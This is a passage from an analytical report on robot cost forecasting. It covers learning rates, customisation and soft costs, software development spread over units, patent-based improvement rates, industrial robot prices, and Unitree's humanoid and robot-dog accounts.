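The rates generally fall from type 1 to type 3, but the two estimates for combined-cycle plants span almost the whole recorded range. Schmidt told Roberts that the grid can help a forecaster choose between a learning rate of 10 to 12 percent and one of 20 to 25 percent, but not between 12 and 15 percent. He gave the example of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Most published forecasts of their cost use the learning rate of solar panels, which he considers a mistake because the machines will never be as small or as easy to mass-produce.

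The grid has not been properly tested as a forecasting tool. Malhotra and Schmidt developed it to explain already published learning rates, and they placed technologies on it by judgement. A stronger test would place new technologies on the grid first and compare their learning rates later. *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* calls for a systematic and repeatable way to measure both features.

Customisation could slow learning by preventing makers from applying lessons from one unit to the next. Suppose a product has a learning rate of 20 percent when every unit is the same, but its makers then offer 16 customised versions that share no lessons. Each version has a sixteenth of the total experience. That is four doublings fewer, so each version costs 2.4 times as much as the single version would have. The learning rate is still 20 percent as long as the number of versions stays the same.

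The learning rate falls if the number of versions keeps growing. If the number of versions doubles every time total production quadruples, cumulative production per version doubles only half as often, and the learning rate drops to about 11 percent. If every unit is unique, the learning rate is zero. In practice, many lessons from one version apply to others, so the learning rate would usually fall less than in these examples.

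Climateer describes this problem for biomass plants. Fuel type and moisture vary by location, which makes it hard to design one standard plant that a factory can mass-produce. Regulations can have the same effect if they require different versions of a product in each country or change between projects.

Products can also become more standardised over time. Malhotra told Roberts that early wind turbines came in many designs suited to local conditions, and that manufacturers later developed common platforms and now adapt details such as blade coatings to cold or desert climates. However, he warns against setting standards too early. Some people in India want all electric scooters to use interchangeable batteries, but he thinks engineers need more time to find the best design. Makers of general-purpose robots face the same trade-off, since a standard design would give them longer production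 runs but could lock in a poor choice of hand or joint.

For its cost to keep falling, a simple, standardised product also needs a manufacturing process with enough steps to improve. Schmidt compared a stone axe, which takes perhaps five steps to make, with a solar module, which takes hundreds. A toolmaker soon runs out of ways to make the axe more cheaply, but module makers kept finding savings, for example by slicing silicon into thinner wafers and handling them faster. Schmidt was drawing on research that he and Malhotra had not yet published when they spoke to Roberts.

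A general-purpose robot easily meets this condition because it has many parts that each take several steps to make. Its design is closer to a car's than to a solar module's, which would make it type 2 at best. How much customisation it needs depends on how often it can take on a new job with only a software change.

### Installation and other customised work

Many products combine a standardised part with customised work. Solar panels are made in factories, but someone also has to design each system, get permits, find customers and install the panels on a particular roof or field. The costs of this work are called soft costs. Pratama and colleagues report that panels account for only 18 to 50 percent of the cost of a large solar plant. The rest includes soft costs and other equipment, such as mounts and cables.

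Healey's records give a learning rate of 22.6 percent for modules and 17.8 percent for complete systems. The comparison is only suggestive, because the module record covers 1975 to 2001 while the system record covers the United States from 1998 to 2011. In a 2023 paper, Magdalena Klemun and colleagues examined the question more directly by separating solar hardware from what they call soft technology, such as permitting and installation procedures. They concluded that most of the fall in cost came from better hardware. Better hardware can also reduce soft costs. For example, if modules are more efficient, a crew installs fewer of them for the same power.

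Customised work has a low learning rate, so, like the vacuum cleaner's housing, it makes up more of the cost as the rest of the product gets cheaper. The table assumes that the learning rate is 23 percent for the hardware and 5 percent for the customised work, and that experience in both doubles at the same time.

| Customised work as a share of the initial cost | Fall in total cost, first doubling | Fall in total cost, tenth doubling | Average learning rate over ten doublings |
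|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 20% | 19% | 12% | 16% |
| 50% | 14% | 7% | 10% |
| 80% | 9% | 6% | 7% |

If customised work starts at 20 percent of the cost, it makes up about two-thirds of the total after ten doublings. A forecaster who measured the learning rate over the first doubling would get 19 percent and would predict a price after ten doublings about a third below the actual price. The same would apply to the total cost of using a robot if a technician had to adapt each one to its building.

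Producers can reduce the customised work per unit by moving it into factories or spreading it over more units. Wilson and colleagues note that standard mounts and other equipment let solar companies do more of the assembly off site. Larger projects spread the cost of design and grid connections over more panels, which helps explain why Pratama and colleagues found that doubling a solar project's size cut its cost by 22 percent. A warehouse buying 100 robots could spread its set-up costs in the same way, but a household buying one could not.

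Customised work can also get harder as an industry expands. Offshore wind developers built in shallow water near the coast first, then moved to deeper sites further out. Pratama and colleagues give this as a major reason why the estimated learning rate for offshore wind is negative. Robot makers could face a similar problem if they sell to the easiest workplaces first and then have to adapt their machines to more difficult ones.

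### Why the separate effects are uncertain

In these data, small products also tend to be simple and standardised, which makes it hard to tell which feature affects learning rates. Wilson and colleagues counted the component parts of energy-using technologies and found that unit cost accounts for 77 percent of the variance in the number of parts, though a part count is only a rough measure of design complexity. The solar module and the reactor differ in size, number of parts, need for customisation and construction time, so comparing them cannot show which difference caused the gap in their learning rates.

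A much larger sample would help separate the effects of size and part count. Because the two overlap by 77 percent, the variance of each estimated effect is more than four times what it would be if they were unrelated. Researchers would need about 135 technologies to estimate the effects as precisely as they could with 31 if there were no overlap.

The overlap also limits how much a forecaster gains from knowing more than one of these features. Unit size accounted for 33 percent of the variance in learning rates in the study by Wilson and colleagues, and Basnet and Magee's word count for complexity accounted for about 31 percent of the variance in yearly improvement rates. If the two measures were unrelated and both figures applied to learning rates, together they would account for 64 percent and reduce the forecaster's standard deviation from 9 points to about 5.4. If they overlapped as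 much as unit cost and part count do, they would account for only about 34 percent, and the standard deviation would be about 7.3. This calculation is rough because it combines results from different sets of technologies, but it suggests that complexity adds little to a forecast that already uses unit size.

Customisation is even harder to separate because researchers have no standard measure of it. Malhotra told Roberts that one option would be to measure how much designs on the market vary. He and Schmidt were also working with Lynn Kaack, a machine-learning researcher, to estimate complexity from the text of patents.

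General-purpose robots may not follow the usual pattern, in which smaller products have higher learning rates. A robot is about the size of a large household appliance, which suggests fast learning, but its tightly linked motors and gears suggest slower learning. Studies of energy technologies provide little evidence on this combination because they include few products that are both small and complex. Sweerts and colleagues' trend line gives a learning rate of 18 to 19 percent for a 1-kilowatt machine, which is therefore probably somewhat too high for a robot.

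## Software content

A general-purpose robot would depend on software far more than most products with recorded learning rates. Better software lets the same robot do more work, which can lower the cost per task without changing the cost of the robot. Software is also almost free to copy once developed, so the development cost per robot falls as sales grow. Either effect can raise a measured learning rate even if manufacturing doesn't improve.

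### Predicting improvement from patents

Researchers have seldom measured how fast software improves, so the broadest evidence is indirect. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses patents to predict yearly improvement rates for 1,757 technology domains. A domain is a group of inventions that perform the same function using the same body of knowledge, such as electric motors or magnetic data storage.

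American patents carried codes from both a national and an international classification. Each domain consists of the patents shared by one class from each system. For example, the American class for combustion engines and its international counterpart share about 20,000 patents. The domains exclude pairs of classes with fewer than 100 shared patents and pairs with no more overlap than chance would produce. Together, the domains contain 97 percent of about 5.1 million patents from 1976 to mid-2015.

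They then predicted each domain's improvement rate in four steps:

1. Calculate how central each patent is in the network of citations. Patents cite earlier patents, which forms chains, and a patent is central if many of the chains connecting other patents pass through it.
2. Correct for differences in citation habits. Singh and colleagues shuffled the citations 1,000 times, keeping the number and age of each patent's citations the same. They compared each patent's real centrality with its centrality in the shuffled networks, then ranked it from 0 to 1 among patents of the same year.
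3. Average the scores of all the patents in a domain.
4. Convert the average into a yearly improvement rate, using a line fitted to 30 technologies whose improvement researchers had measured directly.

The reasoning is that a technology with central patents probably benefits more from advances in other fields. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, found that a closely related measure of centrality accounted for 64 percent of the variance in improvement rates among the 30 technologies.

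The predicted rate is the number k in

Q(t) = Q₀ × e^(kt)

where Q is performance, such as computing speed per dollar or energy stored per kilogram, and t is time in years. Because k compounds continuously, high values mean much faster growth than they appear to. A k of 35 percent doubles performance every two years, and a k of 100 percent multiplies it by 2.7 every year. The table gives some of the predictions, with the robotics figure from a separate report.

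| Domain | Predicted k per year | Performance after one year, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Network management software | 228.8% | 9.9 |
| Software for engine control | 175.9% | 5.8 |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | 1.5 |
| Image analysis and digital watermarking | 42.1% | 1.5 |
| Robotics | 18.5% | 1.20 |
| Combustion engines | 14.0% | 1.15 |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 1.14 |
| Electric motors | 8.8% | 1.09 |
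| Candles | 2.8% | 1.03 |

Most technologies improve slowly. More than 60 percent of the domains have a predicted improvement rate below 12.5 percent, and 82.7 percent are below 25 percent. The 20 fastest domains all involve software, mostly for running networks, protecting data or delivering content online. The slowest are simple mechanical products, such as handles, tow hitches and clothes hangers.

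Published accounts give different figures for the highest rate. The think tank ITIF (2020) reports 288.8 percent, but the preprint's abstract, tables and appendix all give 228.8 percent, so ITIF probably miscopied one digit. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives the top rate in the 2021 journal version as 216 percent, for software that exchanges information between systems. That domain ranked second in the preprint, at 213.9 percent.

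### The figure for robotics

The preprint does not list robotics by name among its domains. Christopher Mims, a technology columnist, reported the 18.5 percent figure in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2021, and Supply Side Liberal's blog post *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means for the Future* (2021) quotes the passage. The figure may come from the researchers' online search tool, which gives a rate for any keyword a user enters.

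The curve that Singh and colleagues fitted to all 1,757 rates implies that robotics is improving faster than about 70 percent of technologies. Its rate of 18.5 percent is still slightly below the average of 19 percent, as Mims remarked, because a small number of very fast software domains raise the average.

The prediction for any single domain is imprecise because centrality leaves about a third of the variance among the 30 measured technologies unexplained. Given how widely their rates vary, a rough calculation puts the typical error at a factor of about 1.6. The true rate for robotics would then have about a two-thirds chance of falling between 12 and 29 percent. The rates also depend on how researchers sort the patents. Singh and colleagues assigned each patent to one domain, and when they let patents count in several, the rates changed by a standard deviation of about 26 percent.

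The software predictions are even less certain. Singh told MIT News that long-term measurements of software performance "have rarely, if ever, been made". According to Basnet and Magee, the 28 domains with measured rates improve by 3 to 65 percent a year, so a prediction of 228.8 percent is far outside the range of the data behind it. The predicted rate also grows exponentially with centrality, so when centrality is high, a small error in it causes a large error in the predicted rate. The evidence that software improves faster than most hardware is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular software rate.

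Singh and colleagues also found that the number of patents in a domain explains only about 2 percent of the variation in its improvement rate. They conclude that research effort within a domain matters less than progress elsewhere. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, partly because their correction for citation habits removes much of any link between a domain's size and its centrality. The result concerns patents rather than production, so it does not contradict the wartime finding that making more units lowers their cost.

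Even an accurate rate would not be a forecast for general-purpose robots. The patent data end in June 2015, when nearly all robots in use were built for a narrow set of jobs, such as welding or vacuuming. The rates also describe the best designs at each date, not the average product on sale.

### From a yearly rate to a learning rate

Dividing a predicted yearly rate by the growth rate of cumulative production gives an experience exponent (Sahal's identity), which determines the learning rate. The learning rate here applies to the cost of a given amount of performance. The table shows how much it depends on the assumed growth.

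| Yearly growth in cumulative production | Electric motors (k = 8.8%) | Robotics (k = 18.5%) | Semiconductor devices (k = 42.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 74% | 95% |
| 20% | 28% | 51% | 80% |
| 30% | 21% | 39% | 68% |
| 50% | 14% | 27% | 52% |
| 100% | 8% | 17% | 35% |

A forecaster could get almost any learning rate for robotics by changing the assumed growth rate of production. The appropriate rate is the growth of robot production during the years the patents cover, because the calculation has to compare improvement and production over the same period. Using the much faster growth that people expect for general-purpose robots would make the learning rate look too low.

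Most of the robotics values in the table are well above the recorded rates for complete machines, such as 14 percent for the Model T. This gap is expected because k covers performance as well as cost.

The projected cost also depends on whether progress follows Wright's law or the generalised Moore's law. Suppose robot production grew by 30 percent a year in the past, so the learning rate for performance was 39 percent, and that cumulative production now doubles every year for ten years. The cost of a given amount of performance falls about 130-fold under Wright's law, where progress depends only on production, but about 6-fold under the generalised Moore's law, where it depends only on time.

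### Information and energy technologies

Historical performance data, as well as patents, provide evidence that technologies for handling information improve faster than technologies for handling energy. Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, compared more than 100 years of data on how well people could store, transport and transform information and energy. Information technologies improved by 19 to 37 percent a year and energy technologies by 3 to 13 percent.

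Koh and Magee attribute the gap to modularity, building on Whitney's argument about high-power machines. Singh and colleagues suggest that software improves so fast for the same reason, since programmers deliberately keep its components separate. A robot contains both kinds of technology, so its computing could improve several times as fast as its motors.

A machine does not necessarily improve as fast as its computing. Engine-control software has a predicted improvement rate of 176 percent a year, compared with 14 percent for the engine itself. Cars have gained from better software, but their speed and fuel use still depend heavily on the engine, tyres and weight. Similarly, better software will do little for a robot whose motors are too weak to lift a box. Where a robot is limited by its judgement, as in sorting a pile of mixed laundry, better software could matter more than any hardware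 change.

Koh and Magee's figures are also yearly, so they don't show that information technologies have higher learning rates. Suppose an information technology improves by 28 percent a year while its cumulative production grows by 50 percent, and an energy technology improves by 8 percent while its production grows by 10 percent. If the improvement rates are compounded continuously, the learning rate for performance is 38 percent for the information technology and 44 percent for the energy technology. Part of the gap in yearly rates may reflect how quickly people bought computers and phones.

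The yearly rates may not be constant either. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, reanalysed six of the information technology records that Koh and Magee had gathered, five of which began in the nineteenth century. All six improved faster than exponentially, with performance doubling in less and less time. This is compatible with a constant learning rate if production growth also accelerated, but the study did not test that. Several curves fitted the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts, so the acceleration is a poor basis for predicting how fast a robot's software will improve.

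In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (working paper 2014, journal article 2016), Magee, Basnet and colleagues tested whether time or effort better explains improvement in 28 domains. Performance followed a clear exponential trend over time in all 28. Effort, measured by number of patents, fit equally well in fewer than half. They concluded that the generalised Moore's law, which describes exponential improvement over time, is better for long-term progress across many designs, while experience curves may suit a single design in one factory.

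This result is weaker evidence against Wright's law than it may seem, because patent counts are a poor substitute for the number of units made. It does suggest forecasting a robot's abilities separately from its manufacturing cost. Abilities depend partly on software and chips that other industries are improving, so time may predict them reasonably well. Assembly cost probably depends more on how many robots the factory has made.

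### Spreading the cost of software

Suppose a company spends $500 million developing a robot's software and $30,000 on the hardware for each robot. If the hardware never gets cheaper, the average cost after y robots is

average cost = $500 million / y + $30,000

The first 10,000 robots cost an average of $80,000 each, of which $50,000 is software. After 20,000 robots, the software cost per robot has halved to $25,000 and the average total cost is $55,000. The average has fallen 31 percent over one doubling of production, although the company has not learned to make robots more cheaply.

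The apparent learning rate over any doubling is half of software's share of the average cost at the start of that doubling, because doubling y halves the software cost per robot and leaves the hardware cost unchanged. At 10,000 robots, software is 62.5 percent of the average cost, so the next doubling lowers the average by 31 percent. At 100,000 robots, software's share is 14 percent, and the next doubling lowers the average by 7 percent.

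The table extends the example and adds a version in which the hardware has a true learning rate of 15 percent, starting from $30,000 at 10,000 robots.

| Robots made | Software cost per robot | Average cost, hardware at $30,000 | Fall over the next doubling | Cost with hardware learning at 15% | Fall over the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 | 31% | $80,000 | 37% |
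| 20,000 | $25,000 | $55,000 | 23% | $50,500 | 32% |
| 100,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 | 7% | $22,500 | 23% |
| 200,000 | $2,500 | $32,500 | 4% | $17,400 | 20% |
| 1 million | $500 | $30,500 | 1% | $10,700 | 17% |

A forecaster who assumed the measured 31 percent fall would continue for ten doublings would predict a cost of about $1,900 per robot at 10.24 million robots. The actual cost would be just over $30,000 if hardware costs stayed constant, or about $6,000 if hardware had a 15 percent learning rate. The forecast is too low because spreading a fixed cost over more robots lowers the cost per robot only until each robot's share of the fixed cost is negligible.

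Early data on robot costs could easily contain this error, because development is the largest part of the cost when a company has sold few units. A safer method is to forecast the hardware cost with a learning rate, then add the development budget divided by expected unit sales. This also shows which assumption affects the result most.

Prices may not follow average cost. A company that expects to sell 200,000 robots could charge $32,500 for each one from the start and lose money until it had sold enough to cover its costs. A learning rate calculated from its prices would be zero. Another company might set a high price at first to recover its development costs sooner, which would make its learning rate look high.

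The number of companies also affects the average cost. If ten companies each spend $500 million on their own software and share sales of 200,000 robots equally, each makes 20,000 and has an average cost of $55,000. One company that spent $500 million on software and made all 200,000 would have an average cost of $32,500. Cumulative production for the whole industry therefore overstates how far software costs have spread, unless the companies use common software.

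### When the fixed cost keeps growing

The example also assumes that a company stops paying for software once the robot is on sale. In practice, companies have to keep paying to fix faults, add abilities and adapt the software to new hardware. If a company spends $500 million a year on this work and sells 100,000 robots a year, software costs $5,000 per robot for as long as sales stay at that level, even as cumulative production keeps doubling.

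Smartphones are a useful comparison because they are physical products that need a lot of software. Apple's annual reports show that it sold 40 million iPhones in its 2010 financial year and spent $1.8 billion on research and development across all its products. In 2018 it sold 218 million iPhones and spent $14.2 billion. The reports do not separate software from hardware research or divide the spending between products, so any figure for research spending per phone is an estimate.

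If Apple divided its research budget among products in proportion to their revenue, it spent about $17 on research per iPhone sold in 2010 and $41 in 2018. Annual iPhone sales grew more than fivefold between those years, which would have cut the cost to about $3 per phone if the research budget had stayed at its 2010 level. Inflation was about 15 percent, so it explains little of the increase. Apple's average revenue per iPhone also rose, from about $630 to $766, while the phones became much more capable.

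The iPhone figures show that a company can respond to higher sales by spending more on development instead of letting the cost per unit fall. They do not show that iPhone manufacturing had a low learning rate, since a 2018 phone was a very different product from a 2010 one. Robot makers would also have a strong reason to spend more on development as sales grew, because each new task their software could handle would make every robot worth more to its owner.

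## What robots have cost so far

Industrial arms have the longest price record of any type of robot. Factories have bought them since the 1960s, and the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, publishes yearly figures for units and sales value. Most arms are not general-purpose robots, but both use similar motors, gears, sensors and controllers.

### Industrial arms

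The IFR's yearly figures add up to about 450,000 industrial robots installed in factories worldwide by the end of 1990, 1.6 million by 2005, 2.3 million by 2011, 3.8 million by 2017 and 7.2 million by 2024. The 1990 total is the least certain. Cumulative production doubled only four times in those 34 years, so any learning rate for industrial robots is sensitive to small errors in price.

The IFR valued the 166,000 robots installed in 2011 at $8.5 billion, or about $51,000 each. It valued the 542,000 installed in 2024 at $16.7 billion, or about $31,000 each. The learning rate follows in three steps:

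1. Count the doublings. Cumulative installations grew from 2.3 to 7.2 million, a factor of 3.13, and log₂ 3.13 = 1.65 doublings.
2. Measure the price change. The 2024 price is 60 percent of the 2011 price. American consumer prices rose by about 40 percent in between, so after inflation it is only 43 percent.
3. Spread the change over the doublings. 0.43^(1/1.65) = 0.60, so the learning rate is 40 percent. Without the inflation adjustment, it is 27 percent.

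A learning rate of 40 percent would put welding arms level with computer memory, which is hard to believe. The exchange rate explains part of it. Japanese companies make a large share of the world's industrial robots, and the dollar bought about 80 yen in 2011 and 151 in 2024. A robot that sold for 4 million yen in both years would have fallen from $50,000 to $26,000 without getting any cheaper to make. The mix of buyers also changed. China's share of new installations rose from 14 to 54 percent, and many of its factories buy small, cheap arms for assembling electronics.

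Published estimates differ even more. In 2017 the consultancy McKinsey wrote that the average robot price had halved in real terms over 30 years. The economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels reported in 2018 that prices in six rich countries fell by about half between 1990 and 2005 alone. ARK Invest, an American fund manager, put the average price at about $69,000 in 2005 and $27,000 in 2017. The table shows the learning rate each estimate implies, based on the installation totals above and treating McKinsey's decline as starting in 1990.

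| Price figures | Period | Fall in price | Doublings | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, after inflation | 1990–2017 | 50% | 3.08 | 20% |
| IFR, before inflation | 2011–2024 | 40% | 1.65 | 27% |
| Graetz and Michaels | 1990–2005 | 50% | 1.83 | 32% |
| IFR, after inflation | 2011–2024 | 57% | 1.65 | 40% |
| ARK Invest | 2005–2017 | 61% | 1.25 | 53% |
| Graetz and Michaels, adjusted for quality | 1990–2005 | 80% | 1.83 | 58% |

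These series cannot all describe the same robots. If prices halved by 2005 and then fell another 61 percent by 2017, the total fall was about 80 percent, but McKinsey reports a fall of only half over a longer period. ARK's price level also looks low, since the IFR's own figures for 2017 work out to about $42,500 per robot.

ARK's forecast gives a way to test the steepest rates. ARK expected the average price to fall below $11,000 by 2025, a drop of 60 percent from 2017. The IFR average fell by 28 percent between 2017 and 2024, or about 43 percent after inflation. Even after this large fall, it was nearly three times the price ARK had forecast for 2025.

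Adjusting for quality nearly doubles the learning rate calculated from Graetz and Michaels's figures, to 58 percent. The adjusted series is an estimate of the price of a robot with constant performance, so gains in speed, precision and reach count as price cuts. The rate is so high because the adjusted price fell by about 11 percent a year while cumulative installations grew by only about 8.5 percent a year. Like the Santa Fe rates above 50 percent, it cannot last. Much of the improvement probably came from better chips and software developed in other industries, which would have reached robot makers whether or not they built more robots.

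Official counts also differ. China alone produced 794,781 industrial robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Акциите на китайския производител на роботи Unitree поскъпнаха с над 16%* (2026). That is well above the IFR's count for the whole world in 2024. Growth explains part of the gap, but China's statistics also appear to use a broader definition. A broader count would add recent doublings of cumulative production and lower the estimated learning rate.

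The lowest estimate in the table, 20 percent, covers the most doublings and is adjusted for inflation, so it is probably the safest figure for the bare arm, though 30 percent is also defensible.

### The cost of an installed system

The IFR has usually estimated that an installed robot system costs about three times as much as the robot alone. About two-thirds of the total therefore goes to integration, meaning grippers, safety fences, conveyors, programming and engineering work.

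The system also seems to get cheaper more slowly than the arm. In 2015 the Boston Consulting Group estimated that a spot-welding system in the American car industry cost $182,000 in 2005 and $133,000 in 2014, a fall of 3.4 percent a year. In ARK's figures, the cost of the arm fell 7.5 percent a year. The true gap may be smaller, because the two sources cover different robots and ARK's figures show a steep decline.

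Suppose a $150,000 system contains a $50,000 arm with a learning rate of 30 percent and $100,000 of integration with a learning rate of 5 percent. After three doublings, the arm costs $17,000 and the integration $86,000. The system's total cost has fallen by only 12 percent per doubling.

General-purpose robots are attractive largely because, by avoiding this work, they could save their owners much of the integration cost, even if the machine itself were more expensive than an arm. They would lose that advantage if they still needed their own grippers, fences and engineers.

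### Robot dogs, vacuum cleaners and drones

The best cost record for a robot closely related to the humanoid comes from the accounts of Unitree, a Hangzhou company that makes four-legged robots and humanoids. Unitree filed for a stock market listing in March 2026, and an English translation of its prospectus by saranormous (2026) gives units sold, revenue and total production cost for each product line. Dividing revenue and production cost by units sold gives these averages for the four-legged robots. Gross margin is the share of the price left after production cost.

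| Period | Robots sold | Average price (yuan) | Average production cost (yuan) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,403 | 38,600 | 22,300 | 42% |
| 2023 | 3,121 | 38,300 | 21,500 | 44% |
| 2024 | 7,136 | 32,300 | 15,700 | 52% |
| January–September 2025 | 17,946 | 27,200 | 12,100 | 55% |

Unitree's cumulative sales doubled 3.7 times if only sales since 2022 are counted, which gives a learning rate of 9 percent for price and 15 percent for cost. But Unitree had been selling robot dogs since 2017, and if it sold 2,400 before 2022, the rates rise to 12 and 20 percent. Chinese consumer prices barely changed over the period, so adjusting for inflation makes little difference.

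Unitree's prices understate its learning because the company kept part of the savings as profit. It attributes the savings to better manufacturing processes, cheaper bulk purchasing and changes in the mix of models. It sells small consumer robot dogs, the cheapest of which now starts below 10,000 yuan (about $1,500), and large industrial ones for inspecting power stations. A shift towards small dogs would lower the average cost without any learning, while a shift towards large ones would hide some of the learning.

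Robot vacuum cleaners show that a robot can succeed without getting cheaper. The American company iRobot launched the Roomba in 2002 at $199, or about $280 in 2019 dollars. By 2019 it had sold more than 25 million home robots, and its best Roomba cost $999, or $1,299 with a dock that emptied it. Unlike the first Roomba, this model mapped the house and planned its route. iRobot had mostly used cheaper parts to improve its vacuum cleaners rather than lower their prices. Its prices don't represent the whole industry. Chinese competitors sold capable models for less, and iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025.

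Small drones have become cheaper. The Chinese company DJI launched its first Phantom in January 2013 at $679 without a camera, or about $930 in 2024 dollars. In September 2024 it launched the Neo at $199 with a camera. DJI does not publish cumulative production, so the learning rate depends on a guess at how many times it doubled. The rate would be 14 percent with ten doublings and 20 percent with seven. The two drones are also not directly comparable, because the Neo weighs 135 grams, a fraction of the Phantom's weight, and a smaller machine needs smaller motors and a smaller battery.

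### Humanoid prices and shipments

Companies sold very few humanoids before 2024. Unitree sold five in 2023 and 410 in 2024. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts Chinese shipments in 2025 at 14,400, about 80% of the world total, which implies about 18,000 worldwide, while the research firm Omdia counted about 13,000.

Growth continued in 2026. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The Chinese company AgiBot led that quarter with 28.8 percent of shipments, followed by Unitree with 26.1 percent and UBTECH with 19.8 percent. American makers were far behind in 2025, with about 150 units each for Figure AI and Agility Robotics, according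 to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* (2026).

The highest starting price is now almost a hundred times the lowest. The table lists some starting prices, converted at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar. The yuan prices for Bumi, R1, K1 and T1 come from ECNS's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026). The dollar prices come from *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment by the research institute Epoch AI.

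| Robot | Maker | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumi | Noetix Robotics | 9,998 yuan ($1,500) | June 2026 |
| R1 | Unitree | from 26,900 yuan ($4,000) | June 2026 |
| K1 | Booster Robotics | from 29,900 yuan ($4,400) | June 2026 |
| T1 | Astribot | from 89,900 yuan ($13,200) | June 2026 |
| G1 | Unitree | $13,500 | February 2026 |
| NEO | 1X | $20,000, or $500 a month | February 2026 |
| Figure 03 | Figure AI | $130,000 | February 2026 |

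The top figure may be too low for some machines. *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop* (Edwards, 2026), an opinion piece by an executive who sells competing warehouse robots, reports that one leading developer put its cost at several hundred thousand dollars per robot.

Average prices are more informative than starting prices because they reflect what customers bought. Leju Robotics told ECNS that the average price of its Kuavo humanoid fell by nearly 26 percent in 2025, to 308,100 yuan ($45,000). AgiBot shipped 9,700 robots in the first half of 2026 on revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). That is about 200,000 yuan ($30,000) per robot, but the average price is probably lower because the revenue also includes robot hands and other products.

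### Learning rates from Unitree's accounts

Unitree is the only one of these makers with several years of published figures for both price and production cost, and three news reports supply its figures for the full year 2025. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) gives total humanoid sales of 5,632 from 2023 to 2025, or 5,217 in 2025 after subtracting sales in the two earlier years. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) gives 2025 humanoid revenue of 868 million yuan. The gross margins come from 郑 (2026), *宇树科技 IPO路演*, a newspaper report on the share sale.

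| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price (yuan) | Average production cost (yuan) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,400 | 73,200 | 88% |
| 2024 | 410 | 260,700 | 80,100 | 69% |
| 2025 | 5,217 | 166,400 | 61,300 | 63% |

The price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72 percent in two years, while the production cost fell by only 16 percent. Lower production cost explains about 12,000 of the 427,000 yuan price drop. The rest came out of Unitree's margin, which was unusually high in 2023 because hardly anyone else was selling a humanoid. Unitree warns in its prospectus that its first five sales, made that year, are not comparable with those of later years.

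Production cost per robot rose from 2023 to 2024, then fell to 62,200 yuan in the first nine months of 2025. ECNS compares the 2023 and 2025 figures, which makes the decline look steady.

A forecaster has to decide what counts as experience before calculating a learning rate. From the end of 2024, cumulative sales of Unitree's own humanoids rose from 415 to 5,632, or 3.8 doublings, and their average price fell to 64 percent of its earlier level. Since 0.64^(1/3.8) = 0.89, the learning rate is 11 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other choices of experience.

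| Experience counted | Doublings | Learning rate from price | Learning rate from production cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree humanoids, 2023 to 2025 | 10.1 | 12% | 2% |
| Unitree humanoids, 2024 to 2025 | 3.8 | 11% | 7% |
| All makers' humanoids, 2024 to 2025 | 2.8 | 15% | 9% |
| Unitree humanoids and robot dogs, 2024 to 2025 | 1.7 | 24% | 15% |

The row for all makers assumes that they had built 3,000 humanoids by the end of 2024 and shipped 18,000 in 2025, and it uses Unitree's prices for the whole industry. The last row counts robot dogs sold since 2022, which is reasonable because Unitree's humanoids share some components with its dogs. If the company had already learned to make motors and gears cheaply by building thousands of dogs, its first humanoid was not the first unit on its learning curve.

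Each choice is defensible, and the resulting learning rates range from 2 to 24 percent. Even forecasts based only on the cost column differ widely. Ten more doublings would cut the 2025 production cost of 61,300 yuan to about 50,000 yuan at a 2 percent learning rate and to about 12,000 yuan at 15 percent.

Estimates for 2026 are rougher still. Unitree's 26.1 percent share of Counterpoint's third-quarter total comes to about 4,200 humanoids. Its revenue from all products that quarter was 665 million yuan, according to The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*. If humanoids brought in about half of that, as they did in 2025, their average price was roughly 80,000 yuan, half the 2025 level. Unitree's gross margin on all products fell by only about 6 points over the first nine months, to 54 percent, according to ITHome's *宇树科技上市后首份财报公布* (2026).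 Such a small drop in margin suggests that the average price fell because Unitree was selling cheaper machines, probably because more customers chose the small R1. Confirming this would require the company's unit sales and revenue by model.

### Why falling prices mislead

The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 36 percent between 2024 and 2025, and a shift in sales toward a smaller model could explain a large part of the drop. Unitree's first humanoid, the H1, is roughly the size of an adult. The G1, which followed in May 2024, is much smaller and sells for much less. As an invented example, suppose the large robot always cost 600,000 yuan and the small one 160,000, and the large one went from 25 percent of units sold to 2 percent. The average price would fall from 270,000 to about 169,000 yuan, or 37 percent, with no price cut on either robot. Unitree says it also lowered prices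 in 2025, so the change in mix explains only part of the actual fall.

Following one model avoids this problem. Unitree's G1 started at 99,000 yuan at launch, and the prospectus lists it at 85,000 yuan nearly two years later. Unitree has since built more than 10,000 of them, according to chinatechbite's *Unitree Going Public*. If it had made about 300 by the end of 2024, cumulative production has doubled five times and the starting price has fallen by about 3 percent per doubling. Production cost has probably fallen faster, since a company that already undercuts its competitors has little reason to pass on every saving.

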